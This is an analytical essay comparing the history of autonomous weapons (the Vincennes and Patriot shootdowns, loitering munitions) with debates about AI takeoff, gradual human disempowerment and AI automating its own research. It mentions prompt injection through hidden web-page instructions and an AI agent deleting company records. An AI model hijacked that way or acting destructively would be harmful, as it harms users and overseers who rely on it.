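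They also do not know the orders crews work under, which are often secret and change with the situation. The catalogue therefore contains much more information about capability than about permission or use, but the claim that control has become meaningless depends on all three.

Response time is also an imperfect proxy because it measures the shortest time the machine needs, and the crew may have longer to think. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes 50 seconds to cover 15 kilometres. If the radar picks it up at that distance, a gun that can respond in six seconds does not have to fire that quickly. The crew is still under real pressure to let the machine go ahead, because waiting leaves fewer chances to shoot again if the first attempt fails.

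The study also gives better evidence that decision times are short than that they shrank gradually. It reports one response time for each of the five close-in weapons, but testing for gradual change would require a series of times for each weapon across its upgrades. Phalanx could run the whole engagement sequence from the start, so in last-ditch defence operators may have lost most of their decision time in one generation of weapons. At least one upgrade also helped the operator. An infrared camera on the French Crotale system lets its crew see whether a dot on the radar is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

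### Iran Air 655

Published specifications cannot show what operators do under pressure, so Bode and Watts also examined five cases in which air-defence crews shot down airliners or friendly jets. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried the Aegis combat system, which no cruiser had used in combat before. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the frigate *Stark*, whose captain had decided not to fire at it, and commanders in the region had since received more freedom to shoot. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used.

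The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51. In those four minutes his crew took it for an F-14 fighter descending towards them, although it was climbing and Aegis displayed its altitude correctly. The error apparently began because Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number now belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would presumably have seen a descending aircraft. The captain was unaware of the change, and the officer who should have checked the altitude did not do so.

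A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had the same radar data but no Aegis system. Its captain decided that the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane and held fire.

The Pentagon's investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had probably contributed to the crew's mistakes. Bode and Watts think this kind of explanation puts too much blame on individuals. They attribute the disaster mainly to the difficulty of working with such a complex system, and quote doubts that even the best-trained crew could handle so much data under stress.

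Work also thinks the commanders had too much to process, but he draws the opposite lesson, that better software for combining the data might have prevented the shootdown. This is plausible for the altitude error, because a program could have compared the reported descent with the recorded climb and raised an alarm. The *Sides* is some evidence against his view, since it had less automation and its crew made the better decision. But the *Vincennes* was in a gunfight, so the equipment may not explain the difference.

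Work argues that AI could reduce the misidentification of targets. According to an analysis he cites, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces in the war in Afghanistan, and people made most of those mistakes. But people presumably also made most of the correct identifications, so their share of the errors would be high even if they were more accurate than software. A fair comparison needs the error rates of both.

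The case only partly supports the small-steps view. The crew had four minutes, 40 times the response time of the close-in weapons, and they misread an accurate display rather than deferring to a machine that was wrong. The Navy responded by beginning seven years of research and redesigning parts of the display to remove obvious sources of error.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot cases fit Bode and Watts's account better, because the crews trusted a machine that was wrong. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, its designers adapted this mode from Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to work at the edge of space during a nuclear war, where there would be little else to hit and a mistaken shot would hardly matter. Patriot works in lower airspace, which it shares with friendly and civilian aircraft.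 When the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews had official guidance not to use automatic mode.

Patriot crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War to counter a new threat, Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which came in too fast for a person to take part in every step of the engagement. Official statistics credited Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report later put the overall figure below 9 per cent. By then the Army had become very confident in the system, and it went on to reduce its crews' training and experience.

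In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on what research had found about people supervising automated systems. He warned Army developers against relying on the automatic mode, but they did not act on the warning.

In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the jet did not answer the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft. The software's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, though they could have been limited to those Iraq was thought to have. The crew had about a minute to decide. British investigators noted that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

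Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for an attack, and the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor reached where the missile should have been, its seeker found an American F-18 instead.

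The two accidents killed three people and were two of Patriot's 11 engagements in that war. In the second, an officer gave the order that led to the launch, so a human was formally in control. But the officer either did not know or had forgotten what the order would do, and so did not meet Bode and Watts's first condition, and more time would not have helped much.

Hawley's history supports the idea that exceptions become routine. Patriot had its automatic mode from the start, and only the permission to use it changed in 1991. But he also calls the difference between the semi-automatic and automatic modes a "discontinuity", because operators take part in each engagement in the first and mostly watch in the second. The software had grown through many upgrades, but crews could make the largest change in the operator's role suddenly, by flipping a switch.

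Specialists had also noticed the danger. There were reports of near misses in 1991, and a review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had repeatedly performed poorly in exercises. The reviewers were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An Army investigator told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Better monitoring would not have been enough, because the people who could have acted on these warnings did not.

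The Army's reliance on automatic firing was also reversible. After the second accident the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, stopped them from firing without its specific permission. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017. Their drawback is that there is often no time to ask for permission when a ballistic missile is on its way.

The two remaining cases are the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in 2020, which together killed 474 people. They are weaker evidence about automation because it is unclear whether either missile crew was using an automatic mode. Bode and Watts think manual mode is more likely in the Tehran case. They also chose all five cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often operators prevent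 a mistake.

### When human approval makes a weapon worse

Bode and Watts want international law to require their three conditions and to prohibit weapons that cannot meet them. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic also suspects that human control is often an illusion, but doubts that more of it is the answer. Davidovic (2022) argues in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* that some weapons work less well with a person in the loop. A ship's defences against fast missiles may have to react before anyone can make a judgement, and hundreds of drones may share information and change course in ways no operator can follow. If a person makes such a system less accurate, safety cannot be the reason for keeping that person in the loop.

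This depends on evidence about each system, as Davidovic acknowledges. Hawley would probably agree with much of Davidovic's argument. He supports near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, where an operator who trusts the machine too little could hold it back and let missiles through. He objects to using the same mode in crowded airspace with badly trained crews.

Davidovic also describes how control can disappear during testing. Developers test a weapon together with its operators, and when the combination does not perform well enough, the developers often change how the screen presents information. For example, software might correctly identify military targets, but operators reject its advice whenever a target is beside something that looks like a school bus. If the developers remove the confusing detail, the operators agree with the software more often. Accuracy improves,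 but the operators agree partly because the developers designed the screen to make them agree.

This may be the best example of a loss of control that nobody notices, because each adjustment looks like an improvement and the test results support that impression. It also creates a problem for Bode and Watts's remedy, because if a law required an operator who can question the machine, developers could comply with a screen that rarely gives the operator a reason to question it.

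### The same argument about AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a similar argument about society as a whole. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI systems take over more of this work, institutions will need people less and have weaker reasons to look after them. Each replacement may make sense for the organisation making it, especially if its competitors are doing the same. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence "even without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities".

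*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents one version of this as a flow chart in which AI becomes capable enough for widespread use, displaces people from paid work, and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. The paper treats this as one form of a broader risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a single event triggers a catastrophe. Gradual change can therefore cause sudden harm, much as Patriot crews lost skills over a decade and then faced the consequences within minutes.

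The analogy with air defence is loose. A Patriot operator loses control over a particular shot, and a bad shot leaves wreckage and leads to an inquiry. People who gradually lose influence over their economy or government may never have an equivalent accident to investigate. This makes the scenario harder to notice and test than anything in the weapons record.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. The history of weapons gives some reason to doubt a similar assumption, that people will keep handing over control. Armed forces gave up LOCAAS and similar weapons, and buyers of the South Korean sentry gun asked for a human-approval mode. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that competition will prevent most such reversals. It did prevent one for loitering munitions, which Israel continued with after other countries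 had stopped, but it did not for the sentry gun.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also expect AI to change society gradually, but they find this reassuring. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They offer the phrase "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it. They reject the view of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species.

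Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the difference between inventing something and putting it to use. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into inventing a method, developing products, early adoption and wider adaptation. A large language model is an invention, and an editor that helps programmers write code with it is a product. A high test score for the model does not show that the product is useful. Companies, professions and regulators take time over the later stages, which Narayanan and Kapoor think gives institutions a chance to find out what goes wrong and keep people in control. Kulveit and colleagues think people can give control away during that same time.

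*AI is not normal technology*, a reply published on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not make AI comparable to earlier technologies. A slow beginning can be followed by more slow change or by a later acceleration, so the early years are not enough to predict which will come.

The Army had 11 years between Hawley's warning and the Patriot shootdowns but made little use of that time. With both Patriot and Aegis, the services made their main changes only after people had died and investigators could connect the deaths to a particular system. These cases suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism is more plausible for mistakes that somebody can trace, such as an AI agent deleting a company's records, than for a gradual loss of skill or influence, which may never produce an event that forces anyone to respond.

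## The view that autonomy arrives in jumps

Two groups of writers expect a jump. Some who study weapons argue that machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, has made a new kind of weapon possible. Some who study AI in general argue that its abilities could go from modest to overwhelming very quickly, either because AI starts to improve itself or because one missing skill had been holding back all the others. The two arguments are independent, so weapons could have changed gradually even if AI in general changes suddenly.

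### Machine learning as a break in weapons

In July 2015 the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented an open letter on autonomous weapons at a conference in Buenos Aires. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had already signed it. The letter, *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), repeats a description of these weapons as "the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms". The signatories meant machines such as small armed helicopters that search for and kill people who meet set criteria, and thought these would be feasible within "years, not decades". They excluded cruise missiles, and drones for which people make all the targeting decisions.

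Much of the signatories' case for a revolution was about cost. They argued that nuclear weapons need rare and expensive materials, whereas any major military could mass-produce autonomous weapons, which would then reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The ban would presumably not have covered ship-defence guns like Phalanx, since it was limited to offensive weapons.

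Russia's recent drones suggest that the signatories were right about what would be feasible. But cheap drones transformed the war in Ukraine while people still chose nearly all the targets, so the low price mattered before autonomy did. Autonomy could still make a large difference, because an army that no longer needed a crew for each drone could launch far more of them.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues date the jump to roughly the decade before their 2024 paper, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They say earlier weapons either had a remote operator or were autonomous only within a very narrow scope. Until about 2015, the main loitering munition in service was the Harpy, which attacks radars. They count at least 24 models in 16 countries since then, and the targets have widened from radars to armoured vehicles and particular people.

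This makes the change look more abrupt than it was, because the CBU-105 and the South Korean sentry gun had already extended automated targeting to vehicles and people by 2010. Software that could recognise a particular person is newer. The count also draws on published specifications, which do not show what armed forces use.

A stronger argument for a jump is that neural networks make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict. An engineer can read the Harpy's list of radio frequencies and predict what the weapon will attack. Developers train a neural network by showing it thousands of labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, so nobody writes a rule for what a tank looks like. The network can therefore recognise a tank from an angle no engineer thought of, but it can also fail where no engineer expected it to.

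*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to define a new class of systems. A system belongs to the class if it cannot function without machine learning, the machine learning brings risks of its own, and the system contributes to decisions about lethal force. One of those risks is "brittleness", a rapid loss of performance outside the conditions the software was trained on. For example, a model trained on vehicles in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert.

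Their definition applies with or without human oversight. It can cover the targeting database Lavender and a drone whose pilot approves every target, but it excludes the Harpy, which attacks without approval. The break they describe is therefore in how weapons fail, and we can infer little from it about how much people still decide.

Older software also failed in surroundings its designers had not planned for. But after a Patriot system shot down a British jet in 2003, investigators could at least find the criteria that were too broad. A neural network may contain no such rule to correct, so its developers have to retrain it, test it again and hope that the tests cover enough situations. This seriously changes the work of certifying a weapon as safe.

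Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, accept that weapons that select targets have existed for decades, including anti-radar, anti-tank and anti-ship missiles. They describe the early ones as simple and constrained, and think AI makes longer, more open-ended missions possible. Their most advanced category is "full mission autonomy", in which people give a machine a broad goal and it works out its own plan of attack. The German company Helsing has tested software that took full control of a Gripen fighter in air combat against a piloted Gripen, while a person on board supervised.

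Most of the AI now in weapons does much less than this. Wood and colleagues describe a Ukrainian "last mile" module for terminal guidance and a South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose software learned from more than 800,000 image frames. At 24 frames a second, that is a little over nine hours of film, and they doubt that it is enough for a weapon that kills people. The comparison with film somewhat understates the training data, because well-chosen still pictures vary more than consecutive frames, but it still suggests that such software is far from planning a mission.

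Other writers reject the idea of a single break. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, argue that military ideas about these weapons developed continuously and that no single event or technical breakthrough explains them. They also suggest that older weapons may cause less alarm partly because people have had longer to get used to them. If so, autonomous weapons could seem to have arrived suddenly because the public discovered them suddenly. Lundgren and Wood's definition allows for degrees by including a weapon's level of autonomy as an optional element.

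Machine learning was a jump in technique, but it has produced a much smaller jump in what weapons do on their own, because armies have mostly used it to help pilots recognise and hit targets.

### Yudkowsky and Bostrom on a sudden takeoff

In the general debate about AI, "takeoff" means AI's shift from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by speed. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days.

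Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI since the 2000s, gave the best-known argument for expecting AI to advance quickly. As *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) summarises it, an AI that can improve AI would build a successor that is even better at doing so, and the process could keep accelerating. The same paper names François Chollet, an AI researcher, among the critics who reply that such improvement meets diminishing returns or more basic limits.

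The other argument is that a system missing one essential part may not work at all. A car with an engine, wheels and steering but no fuel pump won't run until someone fits the pump. If general intelligence is like this, researchers could assemble most of it over many years with little effect on the world, and adding the last component would then transform the world.

Supporters often point to human evolution. *AI Takeoff*, a reference article, gives the example that a small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees led to a huge difference in ability. If a small change in brain design had that effect, a small change in software might have a similar effect on AI.

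Feedback would make autonomy grow steadily faster, and anyone measuring it closely would see each stage, whereas supplying a missing part would cause a true discontinuity, with almost no warning in earlier results. Both could happen together if the missing part were the skill that let AI do research on itself.

### Christiano's slightly worse version

In the most influential reply, *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. An AI slightly less capable than the most powerful one would already transform the economy and military power, so the most powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker systems had changed.

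Christiano also answers the comparison with chimpanzees, arguing that evolution was not selecting them for science or technology, so their lack of both does not show that a nearly human mind is useless for either. But AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, and will sell systems that only partly succeed.

Christiano also proposed an economic test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 per cent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. A jump straight from 3 per cent to 100 per cent would therefore be a fast takeoff, but it would be slow if there were four years of 19 per cent growth in between.

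"Slow" is misleading here, because growth of 19 per cent would be far outside anything the world economy has experienced, and a change that took a few years would count only as moderate on Bostrom's scale. Tom Davidson, who studies AI forecasting, later built a model in which progress is continuous but AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in only about three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but very steep.

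World output may also be the wrong thing to measure. *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a forum post, applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the speed of a whole process is limited by the parts that haven't been sped up. Suppose a project has ten equal tasks, and AI does some of them in almost no time while people do the rest at their usual pace. The project takes about half as long with five tasks automated, a tenth as long with nine, and almost no time with all ten. AI could therefore improve at a steady rate, task by task, while most of the economic effect came at the end.

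This is a milder form of the missing-part argument, and it partly supports Christiano. A company would pay to finish its projects in half the time, so the half-automated version would sell. The arithmetic is consistent with a very steep final stage, but not with a long period in which AI improves and nobody notices any benefit.

### Feedback in AI research since 2025

AI did very little AI research when Christiano wrote, but it now does a great deal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude, the company's AI, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its main codebase as of May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from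 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

Their paper has an unusual list of signatories for a once speculative subject, including neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. They conclude that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to start one, but are probably getting close.

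Whether AI progress speeds up depends heavily on *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total work ever done on it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that more efficient software means more AI researchers. If *r* is 2, doubling the total work yields four times as many researchers. The next doubling needs twice as much work, but four times as many researchers finish it in half the time. If *r* is 1, each doubling takes as long as the last, and if *r* is below 1, each takes longer and progress slows.

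Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Either condition might not hold, since the estimates rest on limited data and researchers also need computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues note that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. Nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow in that way.

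*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research that AI produces per unit of computing power. In its model, higher capability alone cannot sustain an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of computers, because the same machines have to spread their work over more tasks. Under these assumptions, even an AI that had just acquired the last missing research skill would not set off an explosion unless it also kept improving its own efficiency.

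It is hard to tell how much faster AI research is already going. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 members of its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its latest model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In August the company still did not believe its research was moving twice as fast overall, Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

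Both can be true, because faster staff still have to wait for computers. But researchers disagree widely about how to convert one figure into the other. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, guesses in a note that overall progress would double once researchers worked about 3.5 times as fast, perhaps within a year or so. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about five times, and disputes Anthropic's own estimate, which comes to about 40. METR's guess and the staff's answers can't both be right, because together they imply that Anthropic's progress has already more than doubled in speed.

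People inside AI companies mostly expect acceleration. Clark told Axios in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that AI progress would speed up in the coming years. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki expects further jumps in capability at least as large as past ones, and expects AI to increasingly drive its own development. They know more than outsiders about unreleased systems, but their companies benefit when investors believe them.

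A modest jump may already have occurred. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined an index of model capability on which Anthropic's models had been gaining about 16 points a year. They gained about 8 points in the two months before April 2026, when the old rate would have produced fewer than 3. That put them about four months ahead of trend by this calculation, or nearly seven by the blog's higher estimate. This is a real departure from the trend, but tiny compared with the takeoffs that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind.

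### Whether the last part matters most

Weapons are a good test of the missing-part argument, because engineers automated the engagement sequence piece by piece. Armed forces bought weapons that automated only part of the sequence. If the argument held, they would have had little use for a weapon until the whole sequence worked. The homing torpedo of 1943 could not search for a submarine, but an aircraft's crew could, and the torpedo was valuable because it did the remaining job better than a person. The same was true of heat-seeking missiles and is true of terminal guidance on drones today.

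An incomplete system is useful, then, if people can supply what it lacks. The missing-part argument is stronger when they cannot. A ship's last-ditch defence that tracked a missile but waited for a sailor to identify it might fire too late. Phalanx therefore ran the whole sequence from its introduction. Jamming creates a similar situation in Ukraine, where terminal guidance can save a strike that would otherwise fail completely.

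AI agents resemble the torpedo in some ways. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by August its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced. People supplied the direction and corrections, and the researchers found the agents useful enough to keep using.

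But the torpedo did one step and left the others to the crew, whereas many agents are unreliable: they often attempt the whole job and get some of it wrong, so somebody has to find the errors. Tunguz, an investor, cites a survey in which 84 per cent of software developers used AI tools but only 29 per cent trusted them, and 66 per cent complained of code that was almost right.

Unreliable work can still be useful if it is quick to check. Suppose a task takes an engineer six hours, an agent gets it right half the time, and checking the result takes one hour. The engineer always spends the hour checking and half the time spends another six doing the task by hand, for an average of four hours. The agent therefore saves an average of two hours per task. If checking took three hours, the agent would save no time.

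Nobody can undo a mistaken strike, which helps explain why the Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS. An engineer can test an agent's code and discard it if it fails, so people will use a half-reliable coding agent long before a military would use a half-reliable weapon. Agents that send payments or delete records are closer to LOCAAS, because their mistakes are harder to undo.

In AI research, the most plausible missing part is judgement about which problems to work on and which results to believe. Anthropic thinks progress could accelerate without it, because breakthroughs are rare and most advances come from trying things, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The company also has some evidence that judgement is improving gradually. It selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and had its models suggest what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had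 ended, rated the model's suggestion above the human's in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for the best model of April 2026.

Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher had done badly. In 127 others, where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The results suggest that the models have part of the skill and are improving, as Christiano would expect. However, a test of single steps may miss whatever lets a good scientist choose a project for the next two years.

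Gradual improvement can still produce a sudden change in how people use an agent. If a task has 100 steps and any uncorrected error ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, assuming errors are independent. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. A company that had been checking every result might then stop checking most of them within a few months.

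## The view that weapons are a poor guide to AI agents

The history of homing torpedoes and missile defences can help to predict how AI agents will develop only if similar causes drive both. They may not, because weapons differ from commercial software in who buys them, how often they change and who tries to defeat them. Any forecast from past cases also depends on which cases the forecaster picks, and nobody has a neutral way to pick them.

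### The reference class problem

Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 60-year-old woman is to die within ten years. She smokes and runs marathons. A table for smokers her age gives a higher figure than a table for marathon runners. A table for marathon runners who smoke would fit her better, but it would cover so few people that its figure would be unreliable. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes a 1949 passage in which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this ambiguity.

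The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every major theory of probability, and he distinguished two versions of it. The metaphysical version is whether the woman has one true probability of dying. The epistemic version is which class the insurer should use, given that the choice changes the answer. Hájek answers the metaphysical version by saying that a probability always depends on some condition. The woman has one probability of dying given that she smokes and another given that she runs, and the two don't conflict. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* treats probabilities as the predictions of models and argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. That may settle the metaphysical version, but the insurer still has to choose a class to set a premium.

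*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can compare its predictions with the deaths that follow, and correct its tables if smokers who exercise live longer than expected. AI agents will have only one history, so nobody can correct the choice of reference class in this way before the forecast matters.

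### Reference class tennis

AI forecasters have argued for two decades about which past cases to compare AI with. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky described what he called "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. The economist Robin Hanson had put advanced AI in a class with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of faster growth. He estimated from the earlier growth rates that output would next double every week or two. A forum user called taw had put the same expectation in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, none of which had come true by taw's count. Yudkowsky replied that, if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the start of human design, and predict a bigger change than either of them.

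Yudkowsky suspected that people in such arguments look for a reference class that supports a conclusion they have already reached. Weapons make this easy, because a forecaster who expects smooth growth can cite the upgrades to air-defence systems, and one who expects a jump can cite the atomic bomb.

Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for some predictions. For example, Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before a deadline finished one day before it, which they said was usual when asked about earlier essays. The new essay was as similar to the earlier ones as those were to each other. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) had argued that no past events were similar enough to AI to meet this standard. Hanson (2005) replied in the same mailing-list thread that useful comparisons do not need such a close match. He also suggested looking at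 past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events, presumably because he thought most of those predictions had failed.

In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) proposed using "reference class" only for a fairly large sample of closely matching cases and calling anything looser an analogy, to make the terms clearer. He wrote the post partly in reply to someone who had said that forecasters had to rely on the outside view because nobody had ever seen an AI takeoff. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view works best when there are many earlier takeoffs to count.

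Forecasters can do well even when they have many reference classes to choose from. In the political scientist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, good forecasters often started from a base rate, though they could have chosen many different ones. But most of their questions had answers within about a year, so they could learn which classes worked. By Kokotajlo's standard, the history of autonomous weapons is an analogy to AI agents, because it is a single history whose parts differ greatly.

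### Which way the differences would mislead

An analogy can still be useful if a forecaster knows how it is likely to mislead. The weapons record might mislead about how fast AI agents will gain autonomy, whether they will gain it in jumps, and whether people will notice.

The most obvious difference is the pace of development. The US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major weapons programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. AI companies release new models every few months and can change the software around them in a week. Three changes at 12-year intervals take 36 years, about as long as the US Navy took to get from its homing torpedo to Phalanx, while three changes at monthly intervals take three months. A forecaster who borrowed the military timetable would therefore greatly underestimate how fast AI agents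 will gain autonomy. Frequent releases don't make large jumps more likely, and may divide the same growth into smaller steps, but they leave less time to study each step before the next.

Weapons also tend to have one purpose. Improving the Harpy's ability to find radars did not make it better at finding submarines. A new language model can improve agents for programming, bookkeeping and customer service on the day a company releases it, because all three may run on the same model. The weapons record therefore probably understates the chance that AI agents will suddenly improve at many kinds of work at once. Their permissions are less likely to expand everywhere at once, since a bank and a software company will decide separately what their agents may do.

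Military secrecy makes growth in weapons' autonomy harder to notice. Anyone can try a public AI agent and describe what it did, whereas outsiders still argue over whether particular drones chose their own targets. A forecaster who relied on weapons would overestimate how much of the growth in public agents' autonomy will go unnoticed. The comparison is closer for models that AI companies use internally before release, or never release. Secrecy also distorts the weapons record, because a programme that advanced steadily for ten years can look like a jump when a government reveals it.

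Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful before soldiers use it. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts reviews under its own rules. Most AI agents reach customers without an equivalent review, so a forecaster who relied on the weapons record would expect too much delay and too much official attention to each step. This difference may be shrinking, because military reviews may be less suited to newer weapons. An opinion article in Firstpost argues that Article 36 reviews suit predictable munitions but not machines that adapt. Lawyers would have to repeat the review each time developers retrained a weapon's neural network.

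Fast missiles and jamming pushed armed forces to automate, but most businesses face no such threats. An accountant loses only a minute by stopping to approve an agent's payment. The weapons record therefore probably overstates the pressure to remove people suddenly from decisions in ordinary office work. It is a better guide to computer security, where an attacker's software may act before a person can respond. Enemies also try to deceive weapons, which gives armed forces a reason to keep people involved. AI agents have a similar problem, because a web page can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack any agent that reads it.

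Finally, an army is often the only buyer of a weapon in its country, while more than a billion people use AI. The Pentagon could end LOCAAS with one decision, and the US Air Force could stop Patriot crews from firing without its permission. Nobody can withdraw AI agents from all their users so easily. Because users decide separately how much to trust an agent, total use will usually grow more smoothly than with a single buyer. However, a change to a default setting can cause a sudden jump. If 100 million people use an agent that asks before each purchase, and the company turns off that check for everyone who does not object, tens of millions of people may delegate their purchases overnight without having thought about it.

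The differences mostly suggest that AI agents will gain autonomy faster than weapons did. They have conflicting implications for jumps and notice, so a forecaster cannot simply adjust the weapons record up or down.

### Slow militaries and fast companies

The gap in pace between military and commercial autonomy has also changed over time. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017), Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who then ran a robotics laboratory at Duke University, called military development of autonomous systems "slow and incremental at best". She contrasted it with driverless cars. The Pentagon's research agency began a driverless-car programme in 2004, and when it ended in 2007 the cars could only move slowly around closed courses, with some accidents. Ten years later, she wrote, industry was about to sell the technology around the world, while military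 ground vehicles had made very little progress.

Cummings attributed much of the difference to money and staff. Aerospace and defence companies spent about a third as much on research as the car industry, and in 2015 Uber hired 40 roboticists away from one university centre. She also blamed military culture. The Navy's X-47 began as an autonomous fighter and bomber, but the Navy decided to turn it into a refuelling tanker despite many successful trials at sea. She thought many officers accepted drones in support roles but felt threatened by drones that could take the most prestigious jobs.

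If autonomy in weapons grew slowly partly because pilots were protecting their careers, that slow growth gives the small-steps view of AI little support, because engineers at AI companies gain prestige by automating more.

Cummings also wondered whether armed forces would end up renting AI from companies such as Google and Amazon, and the Pentagon now relies on commercial models. Microsoft took 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available on its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). In January 2026 the Pentagon told its officials to have new models ready for use within 30 days of public release. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists this goal as "AI model parity". Defense One (2026) reported that the same strategy requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use",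 so the military's use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard for force in general.

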